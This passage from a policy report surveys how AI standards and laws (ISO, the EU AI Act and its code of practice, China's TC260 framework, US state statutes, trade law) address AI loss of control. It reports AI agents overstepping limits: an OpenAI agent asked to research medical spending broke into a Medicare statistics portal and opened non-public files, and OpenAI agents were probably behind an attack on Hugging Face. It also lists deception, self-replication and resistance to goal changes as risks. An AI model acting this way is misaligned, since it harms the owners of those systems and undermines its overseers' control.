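ISO could avoid both dangers with a standard that requires an independent test before release and refers to whichever test a safety institute currently recommends. Whoever writes the test would then decide what the certificate means, which is a good reason to prefer a public institute to a consortium such as the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are the developers. However, Roberts and Ziosi found that standards bodies had weak links with the institutes, while MLCommons and the Partnership on AI had formal liaisons with ISO/IEC's AI committees.

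### AGI, agents and the Seoul Statement

ANSI, the American member of ISO, acknowledges in *What Is the AI Singularity?* (2026) that no standard specifically addresses the singularity, the theoretical point at which AI surpasses people and improves itself without their help. It recommends existing standards instead, including ISO/IEC 42001 and the vocabulary in ISO/IEC 22989. ANSI also calls today's large language models narrow AI, "designed to perform a specific task". This classification is hard to reconcile with ISO/IEC 22989, whose main definition of AGI requires only satisfactory performance on a broad range of tasks.

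As of October 2026, ISO and IEC do not appear to have a standard or a project specifically on AGI or loss of control. Their closest work is their specification on the handover of control, along with ISO/IEC 42105, guidance on human oversight that they have been developing.

Autonomous agents are likely to get standards sooner, though perhaps not the ones that matter most for safety. In 2025 ITU found no formal standard for how agents communicate, how they use software tools securely, or how to limit agents that modify themselves. Companies and developers had partly filled the first two gaps with their own specifications, such as Agent2Agent, which lets agents exchange messages, and the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools and data. Like the early internet companies, they need common rules so that their products work together. They have no comparable commercial need for a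 rule on self-modification, so someone else would have to press for one.

ISO, IEC and ITU had an opportunity to do so at their summit in Seoul on 2 and 3 December 2025, which over 300 people from 65 countries attended. ITU's *Key international organizations align on AI standards* lists the four commitments in their joint statement:

- to include social as well as technical considerations in their standards;
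- to deepen understanding of how standards and human rights affect each other;
- to build a more inclusive community for developing and applying standards;
- to work more closely with public and private organisations on AI training and capacity.

None of the commitments mentions AGI, autonomous agents or loss of control. They identify who must act but set no deadlines and promise no particular standard, so it would be hard to show in 2030 that the three bodies had broken them. They respond to two of the weaknesses that Roberts and Ziosi described: the neglect of social questions and the absence of smaller companies, civil society and poorer countries. They do nothing to speed up the work, and the third commitment may slow it further. Some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that efforts to include more people had slowed the work because newcomers kept reopening questions that the committee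 had nearly settled.

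## European and Chinese standards written at a government's request

ISO, IEC and IEEE mostly choose their own subjects, and companies can ignore what they publish. In the European Union and China, however, a public authority can order guidance on AI and then decide how binding to make it. The European Commission has requested standards for the EU's AI Act and organised the drafting of a code of practice for general-purpose models. In China, a standards committee that works under the internet regulator has published a framework that discusses AI escaping human control.

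### How a European standard gains legal effect

The AI Act's requirements are general. Article 17, for example, requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to run a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring the product. High-risk systems include those that employers use to choose staff. Since 1985, EU legislators have set "essential requirements" and standards bodies have supplied the technical detail.

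The process starts with a request from the Commission, which first asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards on 22 May 2023, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The Commission made this request more than a year before the Act became law and sent an amended one in 2025. CEN and CENELEC gave the work to their Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21). National standards bodies appoint the committee's experts and, after public comment, vote on the finished drafts.

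The Commission next checks whether the standard meets the request and the law. If it does, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, and companies that follow the standard gain the presumption of conformity. The European Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

European Commission officials follow the drafting but do not write the text. In February 2026 the Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven of its officials attended JTC 21 as non-voting observers.

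One standard has completed this route. In July 2026 CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the publication of EN 18286, on quality management. The Commission cited it on 14 October, as Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) reported. Providers that apply it are presumed to conform with Article 17, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026).

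Suppose a Danish company sells software that ranks job applicants, and follows EN 18286. An inspector who found the company's procedures inadequate would have to explain why following the standard was not enough. But if the software marks down older applicants because of flaws in its training data, the company cannot rely on EN 18286 for a presumption that it met the Act's separate requirement on data. CEN-CENELEC therefore exaggerates when it claims that the standard "changes everything".

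### Why most of the standards are late

CEN and CENELEC were supposed to finish the standards by August 2025 but postponed adoption to 2026, according to Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards. In May 2026, Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026) gave late that year as the earliest likely date for the full set. By early December, EN 18286 appeared to be the only standard the Commission had cited.

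Part of the reason is that JTC 21 could not simply copy international work. The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for Article 17 because the standard's objective and concept of risk differ from the Act's. About a dozen officials who reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 also found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. That October, CEN and CENELEC decided that a draft could skip the final vote if national members had already approved it during the public comment stage.

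Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself when standards are late or inadequate. According to a recital reproduced by Springlex (2024), the Commission should first consider whether technical complexity caused the delay. In its February reply, the Commission said it was not planning to use this power, though it might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment from August 2026 to December 2027. The new date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices is August 2028. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Defer And Clarify Obligations* (2026) lists late standards and the late appointment of national authorities among the reasons for the delay.

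The postponement was defensible, because companies would otherwise have had duties with no agreed way to meet them. But private bodies writing voluntary standards helped to delay a binding law. Companies that dislike the law now have a reason to slow work on the next standard, although the Commission's account does not suggest that they slowed this one.

In October 2026 the Commission proposed changes that it expects to cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*.

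### Whether the standards reach general AI

The Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025). The Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC covers only the requirements for high-risk systems, so JTC 21's harmonised standards would apply to an AGI only if a company sells it for a high-risk use.

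Article 14 requires high-risk systems to let a person interrupt them with a "stop" button or a similar procedure, which is close to the corrigibility that IEEE's AGI committee wanted. It would require this of an AGI that screened job applicants, but not of the same AGI if its developer used it to write its successor's code, even though a failed shutdown would probably matter much more there.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

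JTC 21 could not have supplied practical detail for the rules on general-purpose models soon enough, so the Act provided for a code of practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, with comments from about a thousand participants, including developers, academics and civil society groups. Yoshua Bengio, who is also involved in several of the expert initiatives on AGI, chaired one of the working groups.

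The Commission had hired consultancies to support the drafting. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that campaigners, including Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, complained that these firms had conflicts of interest. Even if the complaint was justified, it would not show that the thirteen experts were biased, because it concerns the firms that helped to run the process.

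The code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations, and the Commission can designate other models. Rules on AGI usually lack such a measurable threshold, but this one is rough because developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same amount of computing.

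Signatories must assess four risks for every such model. One is loss of control, which the code describes as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists deception, self-replication and resistance to having goals changed among the possible sources. The other three risks are help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation.

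For loss of control, a developer would proceed roughly as follows:

1. It writes a safety framework that divides the risk into tiers, defined by what the model can do, and states which level of risk is acceptable.
2. It tests the model during development as well as before release, normally with independent outside evaluators.
3. If the risk is unacceptable, it adds safeguards or holds the model back.
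4. It sends the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a report on the model.
5. After release it keeps monitoring the model, and reports serious incidents by fixed deadlines.

The reporting deadline depends on the harm. A developer has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights to another computer. OpenAI discovered on 20 July 2026 that its agents were probably behind the attack on Hugging Face. If the code applied to the models involved, the company had until 25 July to send its first report.

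Commitment 8 deals with a question that IEEE's chapter on AGI left open, which is who inside a company answers for the danger. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four responsibilities that a developer must assign:

- Risk oversight, which might go to a committee of the board.
- Risk ownership, which might go to the manager in charge of the model.
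- Support and monitoring, which suits a chief risk officer.
- Risk assurance, which suits an internal auditor.

The report focuses on this division of duties as the area most in need of clarification. The developer must also give these people enough money, staff, information and computing power, which IEEE's review boards were not guaranteed.

The code is more specific than anything the professional societies have written on advanced AI. It identifies who must act, on what and by when. Its weak point is the first step, in which the developer chooses its own limit for acceptable risk. A company could meet its limit for loss of control by setting a generous one.

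But if the company changed its limit, it would have to record how and why it changed its framework and show the new version to the AI Office. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause. It needed no one's consent, and the code would not have required any, but the code would require a signatory to explain such a change to a regulator if the promise was part of its framework under the code.

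### Who signed, and what replaces the code

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the code's first signatories in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No leading Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and find its own way to show that it does.

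Under Article 55, developers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, but signing one does not give a company a presumption of conformity, which only the standard would bring. The Commission's 2025 request to CEN and CENELEC does not cover general-purpose models, so the code will probably remain the main guide for several years.

Its fit with the Act is disputed. The Ombudsman has been looking into possible gaps between the two, including on reporting energy consumption, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*.

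### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and order the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is €600 million for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million, or 15 percent of turnover, for one with a turnover of €100 million. The Commission must take commitments under the code into account when it sets the amount, so signing the code has some value even without a presumption of conformity.

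The 2026 amendments did not delay these rules, but they made the AI Office the sole supervisor of certain AI systems built on general-purpose models. For those systems, the office can carry out inspections and impose periodic penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover while an infringement continues, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Euractiv's *EU asks AI developers to detail their security practices* reported the first visible use of the new powers in August 2026. No fine, recall or formal finding against a model provider appears to have followed by early December. The AI Board, which brings together the member states, discussed AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research on 18 November, but the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) mentions no enforcement against developers. The Commission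 does not have to announce every request for information, so it may be doing more than is publicly known.

### China's framework and loss of control

China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework* in September 2024 and version 2.0 a year later. The committee works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The national computer emergency response centre led the drafting of version 2.0, together with research institutes and companies.

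The framework deals with loss of control more openly than most Western standards. The first version warned that AI might in future acquire outside resources on its own, replicate itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from people. It classed these as ethical risks, along with discrimination and the disruption of traditional social order. Version 2.0 made preventing loss of control part of its guiding principles and added a warning that a system's intelligence might increase sharply and unexpectedly.

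The framework does not claim that existing systems can do these things. Its reference to self-awareness is unhelpful, because a system could resist shutdown without being aware, and there is no accepted test for awareness. The European code avoids this difficulty by listing behaviour that a laboratory can look for.

TC260's recommendations are more practical than its warnings. The first version advises organisations in important sectors to avoid relying completely on an AI system's decisions and to be able to switch quickly to human operation when it fails. Switching to human operation addresses a concern raised by one of IEEE's commenters, that merely turning off a system on an aircraft can cause an accident. Version 2.0 calls for people to keep control at critical points and for emergency mechanisms such as circuit breakers.

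The 2024 framework also proposes registering systems whose computing and reasoning capacities reach "a certain threshold", or that are used in particular sectors. The idea resembles the EU's rule on computing power, but TC260 gave no number, so a developer cannot tell whether its system would have to register. Version 2.0 adds criteria for grading risk, including how intelligent a system is and how widely it is used.

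Neither version of the framework is a law or national standard, and neither sets a penalty, so a developer that installs no circuit breaker has not broken any rule by disregarding it.

### What China has made compulsory

Chinese law distinguishes mandatory national standards (GB) from recommended ones (GB/T). The main mandatory AI standard since the framework is GB 45438-2025, which took effect in September 2025 together with rules from the internet regulator. It requires services to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video, visibly and in the file's metadata. Labelling helps against fraud but has little to do with loss of control.

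TC260's recommended standard on the security of generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect two months later. It grew out of a February 2024 technical document that set numerical requirements. A provider needed a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and its model had to refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it ought not to answer. Many of the 31 risks concern political content, discrimination and personal rights.

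In practice, providers have to meet these requirements. Since August 2023, anyone offering the Chinese public a generative service that could influence public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and file with the regulator. Providers can learn from TC260's tests what officials will expect.

China has therefore set specific rules for what a chatbot may say but only vague ones for what an autonomous system may do. This is partly because counting refusals is easier than measuring whether a model would resist shutdown, and partly because of the government's priorities. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to stronger monitoring of AI risks and better safety supervision, but sets no technical limits for developers.

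*Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (Du, 2025) compared policy documents from 2017 to 2024 and found that binding legislation made up 37.9 percent of the regulatory approaches in the Chinese documents. Du concludes that China relies overwhelmingly on binding law. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a share well under half, and counting mentions cannot show which risks the laws address. The Chinese text that goes furthest on loss of control is voluntary.

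### The two systems compared

| | EU harmonised standards | EU code of practice | TC260 framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ordered it | Commission, by formal request | Commission, under the AI Act | Issued under the internet regulator's guidance |
| Who wrote it | Experts from national standards bodies | Thirteen independent experts, with public input | State bodies, research institutes and companies |
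| Does it cover general AI? | Only in high-risk uses | Yes, above a computing threshold or by designation | Yes, in broad terms |
| Loss of control | Means of interrupting high-risk systems | Mandatory assessment for signatories | Named as a risk, with general advice |
| When the duty begins | December 2027 or August 2028 | During development of a covered model | Not stated |
| Consequence of ignoring it | Provider must prove compliance another way | The same, with possible fines for breaking the Act | None stated |

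TC260's framework has the widest scope because it does not depend on a computing threshold or a planned sale. The European code is much more specific, and it is the only one of the three texts that gives a regulator regular information about whether a developer is losing control of a model. But like the Act, the code does not cover an AGI that a laboratory never puts on the European market.

### Who decides for the public

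A standard on hiring software might have to state how large a gap between the rejection rates of men and women is acceptable. An engineer can measure the gap, but how much of it people must tolerate is a question about rights. If the unelected members of JTC 21 set the limit at 5 percentage points and the Commission cited the standard, an authority would have to start by presuming that a company with a 4-point gap complied.

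Corporate Europe Observatory took this complaint to the Ombudsman in 2025 and also argued that large companies dominate the committee. In a report that January, it had classed 55 percent of the 143 JTC 21 members it examined as working for companies or consultancies and 9 percent as representing civil society.

The Commission replied that in a questionnaire among the experts, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half. The two results may not conflict. A consultant could describe herself as independent while Corporate Europe Observatory counts her among the consultancies, and people who care about diversity may be more likely to answer a questionnaire about it. Neither figure measures who writes most of the text, which depends on who can afford to attend every meeting.

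The Commission also defended industry's role, arguing that turning legal requirements into specifications takes technical knowledge and that companies are the main users of those specifications. It pointed out that an association of small businesses leads the working group on quality management and risk management, and that a trade union representative chairs the group on inclusiveness. The EU helps fund such participation, giving an average of €1.37 million a year to the consumer organisation ANEC and €366,000 to the European Trade Union Confederation. These sums cover all standards work, from toys to batteries, and a single large AI company could easily spend more on AI standards alone. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC nevertheless contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning and believes the standard gives consumers stronger safeguards.

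On the democratic mandate, the Commission answers that elected legislators set the requirements and that it checks each standard before giving it legal effect. Parliament and the member states can then object. This is a real safeguard, since the Commission can refuse to cite a standard. However, the Commission also says it may not interfere in technical content once a standard meets the legal requirements, and the acceptable gap in rejection rates seems to be technical content.

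Under the Commission's checklist, a standard should avoid interpreting legal requirements, but it should also be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, with tests that anyone can reproduce. These conditions are hard to meet together, because a law that requires "appropriate" accuracy has no reproducible test until somebody interprets it. JTC 21 could reduce the problem by standardising how companies measure a gap and leaving legislators or courts to decide how large a gap is acceptable, but companies would then lose some of the certainty they want from a standard.

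People's values conflict less over loss of control than over fairness, so the argument about mandates is less pressing there, but the argument about industry is more serious. A few companies have most of the practical knowledge of the largest models, and they would also bear the cost of a strict test. The code of practice handled this better than JTC 21 does, because independent experts wrote the text and developers could only comment on it.

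### The dispute over secrecy

The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) cites the CEN-CENELEC code of conduct as evidence that transparency is a key principle of the work. Under the same code, participants who use unpublished information from meetings may not reveal each other's identity or employer without consent. The Commission cannot look up who the experts work for, because the platform it uses shows only which national body appointed each one. It is therefore hard to see how the Commission could check for undue influence.

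The two sides also disagree about the law. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public must have access to harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. The Commission reads the ruling as covering only standards already cited in the Official Journal, and says that releasing drafts and minutes would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. The European Ombudsman noted in a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the court had not decided whether the public interest also extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

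Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the rules for the Commission's expert groups to apply to standards committees. The Commission objected that those rules require experts to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude every AI company. That objection is a good reason not to copy the rules in full, but it does not justify keeping the names of experts' employers secret, because publishing them would exclude nobody.

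On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness. The request does not bind the Commission. The Commission's October proposal for new rules on standards would already add transparency requirements and provide free access to finished standards, but Parliament and the member states have yet to agree to it.

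Chinese critics have no comparable office to complain to, although TC260 publishes many draft standards for comment and since 2016 has let some foreign companies, including Microsoft and Intel, take part in drafting. Industry is less likely to capture a committee that works under a powerful regulator, but the regulator's interests have more influence. A standard that specifies which political questions chatbots must refuse affects rights at least as much as one about hiring.

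## How guidance gains legal force, and what happens at the border

In the EU, a voluntary standard gains legal effect when the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, has no such central procedure. Instead, several states have passed laws that give standards legal effect in less direct ways.

### Statutes that make developers explain their use of standards

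Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, on 29 September 2025. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), these are companies that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The computing threshold is ten times the EU's.

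The California Legislature's *SB 53* requires each of these companies to publish a framework explaining how it handles catastrophic risks and describing its approach to "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The Act doesn't require companies to adopt these standards, and it doesn't name any, so a developer could presumably write that it had considered ISO/IEC 42001 and found little use for it.

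The framework has more legal force. A developer that breaks its own published framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only California's attorney general can seek. If a company writes that it tests every model for resistance to shutdown before its staff use it, the attorney general can enforce that promise. The law therefore gives companies a reason to promise little. The maximum penalty is less than 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company it applies to, so a developer could treat a single violation as a minor expense.

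SB 53 does not mention AGI, but its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading the control of its developer or user, if this could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a company's framework must also assess the risk from internal use of its models. An AGI used only inside the company that built it could therefore fall under California's law, though not the EU's. Companies may, however, redact the published framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security.

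### Statutes that reward a named framework

Texas gives companies a legal defence instead of a disclosure duty. Under its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, a company can escape liability if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with a recognised framework for managing AI risk. The Act names one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency. That framework is voluntary and consists of suggestions, so lawyers could argue at length about what counts as substantial compliance.

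Colorado's AI Act of 2024, as originally passed, offered a similar defence and named ISO/IEC 42001 as well, but legislators postponed the Act before it took effect. The Texas defence would give a company building an AGI little protection, because the Texas law exposes the company to little liability. That law mainly prohibits specific intentional acts, such as building a system to encourage suicide, and does not prohibit losing control of a system.

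Illinois's new law on advanced AI lets companies meet its requirements by following "equivalent" federal standards, according to MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*. No such standards exist yet, but if a federal agency wrote some, they could in effect replace the state's rules without Congress passing a law. Whether they did would depend on who judges equivalence and how strictly.

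### Audits and the people who carry them out

The Illinois law, SB 315, is also the first in the United States to require independent safety audits of advanced AI. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Starting a year later, developers with more than $500 million in revenue must hire an outside auditor every year.

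The auditor must work "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. In accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" are detailed rules that the profession wrote and has used for decades. AI safety has no comparable rules, so the first auditors will have to choose their own standard. ISO/IEC 42006, which covers auditors of AI management systems, is an obvious candidate. If the attorney general and the courts accept that choice, a voluntary standard will have become part of Illinois law without any legislator voting for it. This approach is flexible, but it favours whatever method the first few audit firms sell.

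The audit also shares the main limitation of ISO/IEC 42001 certification. The law firm Akerman says auditors determine whether developers follow "their stated protocols". It compares the law to securities regulation, which makes companies disclose facts and leaves the public to judge them. But the developer publishes only a high-level summary of the audit report, so readers may not learn whether the protocol is good.

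Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. This presumably doesn't cover the audit fee, so the auditor has the same reason to be lenient as a certifier under ISO/IEC 42001. A public register of auditors would help if the state could remove bad ones from it. California legislated on the registration of AI auditors in September 2026, as Gizmodo reported in *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California*, but registration alone does not give auditors the standard they lack to audit against.

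Only each state's attorney general can enforce the Illinois law and New York's law on advanced AI, which takes effect in January 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. A person harmed by a model cannot sue under either. California does let employees sue if their company retaliates against them for reporting a danger, which goes further than IEEE's AGI committee, which had only wanted institutions to encourage such reports.

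### Contracts and government purchasing

A buyer can make any standard compulsory by writing it into a contract. The Illinois duties fall on a handful of developers, but Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* predicts that they will reshape vendor contracts and the checks buyers make before a purchase. A hospital group could, for example, refuse to buy a model unless the developer supplies its latest audit summary and agrees to report incidents within three days. If the developer broke the agreement, the group could cancel the contract or sue for its losses, even in a state with no AI law.

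Governments buy enough to influence a whole industry through contract terms. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to include two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, in new contracts for large language models. If an agency cancels a contract over a breach of those terms that the vendor failed to correct, the vendor pays for removing the model. The order imposes no duty on companies that don't sell to the government. It also has little to do with safety, but an agency could use the same kind of clause to require a shutdown test.

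Purchasing works badly for AGI in one respect, because a contract covers what the buyer receives, and the buyer usually has no right to know what the developer is training for itself. A government could ask for that right, but a company with many other customers could refuse.

### Professional codes in negligence cases

Either side in a negligence case can offer a standard or a code of ethics as evidence of what a reasonable practitioner does, even if no legislature has mentioned it. The court decides how much weight to give it.

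American courts do not treat common practice as conclusive proof of reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case, two tugboats had lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no reliable radio to receive weather warnings, and few other tug owners supplied one. The appeal court still held the owner liable, because a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Similarly, a court could find an AI developer careless even if the developer followed ISO/IEC 42001 and did what its competitors did.

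A claimant might also cite principle 2.5 of the ACM Code, which tells professionals to reassess unpredictable systems frequently or not deploy them. The developer would reply that the Code binds ACM's members and not their employers, and could add that software work is not legally a profession. In *Hospital Computer Systems v. Staten Island Hospital* (1992), a federal court in New Jersey refused to apply malpractice law to computer consultants, partly because they need no licence. The claimant can still argue ordinary negligence, but a code of ethics is less persuasive in court when the work doesn't require a licence.

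Under section 5O of New South Wales's Civil Liability Act, a professional is not liable for a service performed in a way that peers in Australia widely accept as competent, unless the court finds the peers' opinion irrational. This rule suits surgery, where thousands of independent surgeons can say what is normal. It suits the most advanced AI less well, because the peers work for a few companies that all have the same interest in what counts as competent.

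### An accord with no legal force

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is an example of guidance with none of these legal connections. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the one-page text commits the companies to four layers of oversight: internal controls, a team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The controls are meant to stop models from hacking or gaining unintended access to technical systems.

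These commitments are reasonable, and they include a board committee, which IEEE's AGI chapter never asked for. But the accord sets no deadline or penalty. It also names no common auditor or testing method, and leaves the companies to develop standards together at regular meetings, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will therefore design the tests, hire the auditors and decide how to respond to bad results.

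Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, called this a "giant loophole" and asked who would audit the auditors. The company she runs certified Anthropic and AWS and would profit from a rule requiring accredited auditors. Her question is still a good one, because an auditor that answers to nobody adds little to a company's own assurances.

The accord could gain some legal force indirectly. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices, so a company that advertised an external audit it had never commissioned could face a federal case. However, federal officials would have to bring that case over a scheme that the president describes as self-policing. A court in a negligence case might also treat the accord as evidence of what careful developers do.

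An executive order issued the same day makes the terminology more confusing. It tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows, so a federal notice about superintelligence may now concern ordinary software, such as a program that sorts mail. Agencies had 60 days to propose a definition. If the definition only renames AI, American officials will need another term for systems far more capable than people.

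### Reaching a developer in another country

Each of these routes works best when the developer is in the same country as the court or regulator. A state may pass laws about foreign conduct that causes harm on its territory, but its police cannot search an office or seize a server abroad without the other state's consent. In practice, a state has power over a foreign developer only if the developer has staff, money or customers within its borders.

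California's courts can recognise a foreign judgment that awards money to an injured person, but the state's statute on foreign judgments excludes fines and other penalties. If Australia fined a San Francisco company that had no Australian assets, the regulator could not use that statute to collect. It would have more influence if it could bar the company from selling in Australia and the company cared about that market.

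Evidence is harder to obtain than money. To find out why an agent entered a computer system, investigators need its instructions, its log of actions and perhaps the model itself, all of which the developer holds. Governments can request this material under mutual legal assistance treaties, but the process often takes months. Australia has a faster arrangement with the United States, in force since January 2024, that lets Australian authorities send orders directly to American technology companies, but only for crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years. The arrangement was written for data that companies hold for their users, such as emails, and may not cover a developer's records of its own experiments.

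A government might ask for the weights, the file of numbers that training produces, so that it could test the model. The developer would resist, because anyone with the weights has the product. Its own government might also forbid the transfer. In January 2025 the United States announced export controls on the weights of some advanced models, and in May, before companies had to comply, it announced that it would rescind them. Under such controls, a developer that received a foreign order for its weights would have had to break one country's law to obey the other's. Testing on the developer's premises avoids the transfer, but it requires the developer to let the testers in and give them a version without the public safeguards.

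Most overlapping duties are less serious than that. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, New York will give them 72 hours, and the EU's code gives them two or five days for some incidents. A company can comply with all three by meeting the shortest deadline, though it may have to fill in several forms. In his signing message, reproduced in Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025), Newsom promised to align SB 53 with any federal standards that were at least as protective, so that businesses would not face "duplicative or conflicting requirements".

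### Relocation and models that stay in-house

A company that dislikes a country's rules can move its headquarters, but it must still follow them if they apply to everyone who sells there. Moving model training is harder because it depends on huge data centres and their power supply. Leaving the market is the more credible threat, especially against a small country. A company that left the European Union would give up a market of 450 million people, compared with fewer than 30 million in Australia.

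Australia's government is trying to bring AI training into the country as well as regulate it from outside. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the government believes local training would give its authorities greater "access and influence" with the leading companies. That is plausible, since Australian courts have jurisdiction over data centres in Australia. But the country has to attract the data centres first, and strict rules might make it less attractive to the companies, which say its copyright law already does.

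Market rules also miss models that developers use only internally. Such a model can still affect someone in Canberra, because an agent with internet access can visit Australian websites from a server in Texas. California's duty to assess internal use addresses this better than a rule triggered by a sale, but an Australian version would have to bind companies whose only connection with Australia may be the websites their agents visit.

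### What trade law can and cannot do

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade gives international standards some influence over national laws. Article 2.4 requires governments to base technical regulations on relevant international standards that exist or are about to be finished, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for the regulation's aim. Under Article 2.5, trade judges presume that a regulation does not create an unnecessary obstacle to trade if it serves a legitimate aim such as safety and follows the international standard.

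Peru used the first of these rules in 2001 to challenge a European regulation that reserved the name "sardines" for one species. An international food standard allowed other species to carry the name with a qualifier, such as "Pacific sardines". The EU lost because it had not based its regulation on that standard, and changed its law the following year.

Something similar could happen with AI. If India required every imported care robot to pass its own shutdown test, and ISO had published a suitable test, a country that exports such robots could object. India would then have to explain why the ISO test was not good enough. The possibility of such a challenge encourages governments to adopt common rules and gives companies a reason to help write them. It also gives ISO and IEC some indirect power over legislation in countries that played little part in their committees.

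The agreement defines international standards bodies as those open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members, but it does not name any. ISO and IEC clearly fit this description, while a group of invited AI developers would not. Whether IEEE does is debatable, because it is open to people and companies from every country but has no national members.

The agreement has important limits for AGI:

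- It covers goods. A robot is a good, but access to a model over the internet is normally a service, and the WTO's agreement on services makes much weaker use of international standards.
- It restrains governments that regulate and does not make any government regulate. A country with no rules on loss of control breaks no obligation.
- It needs a standard to refer to, and ISO and IEC have none on preventing loss of control of an AGI.
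- Only governments can bring a case, and they bring it against other governments. A person harmed by a model has no claim, and neither does a regulator that wants a company's records.

Enforcement has weakened as well. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States has blocked new appointments. The body now has no members, so a government that loses a case can delay the result indefinitely by appealing, unless it has agreed to another procedure.

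### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurer, and opened non-public files. OpenAI says it found no evidence of access to patient records. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which drew on documents tabled in parliament, the agent was internal and lacked the safeguards of public models. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, but the company did not notify the agency that runs the portal until 10 September, when it emailed a mailbox meant for tip-offs from the public.

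The table shows what the main instruments required of OpenAI in this case.

| Instrument | What it required | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| ACM Code | Members must report signs of a risk that might cause harm | ACM, against its members only |
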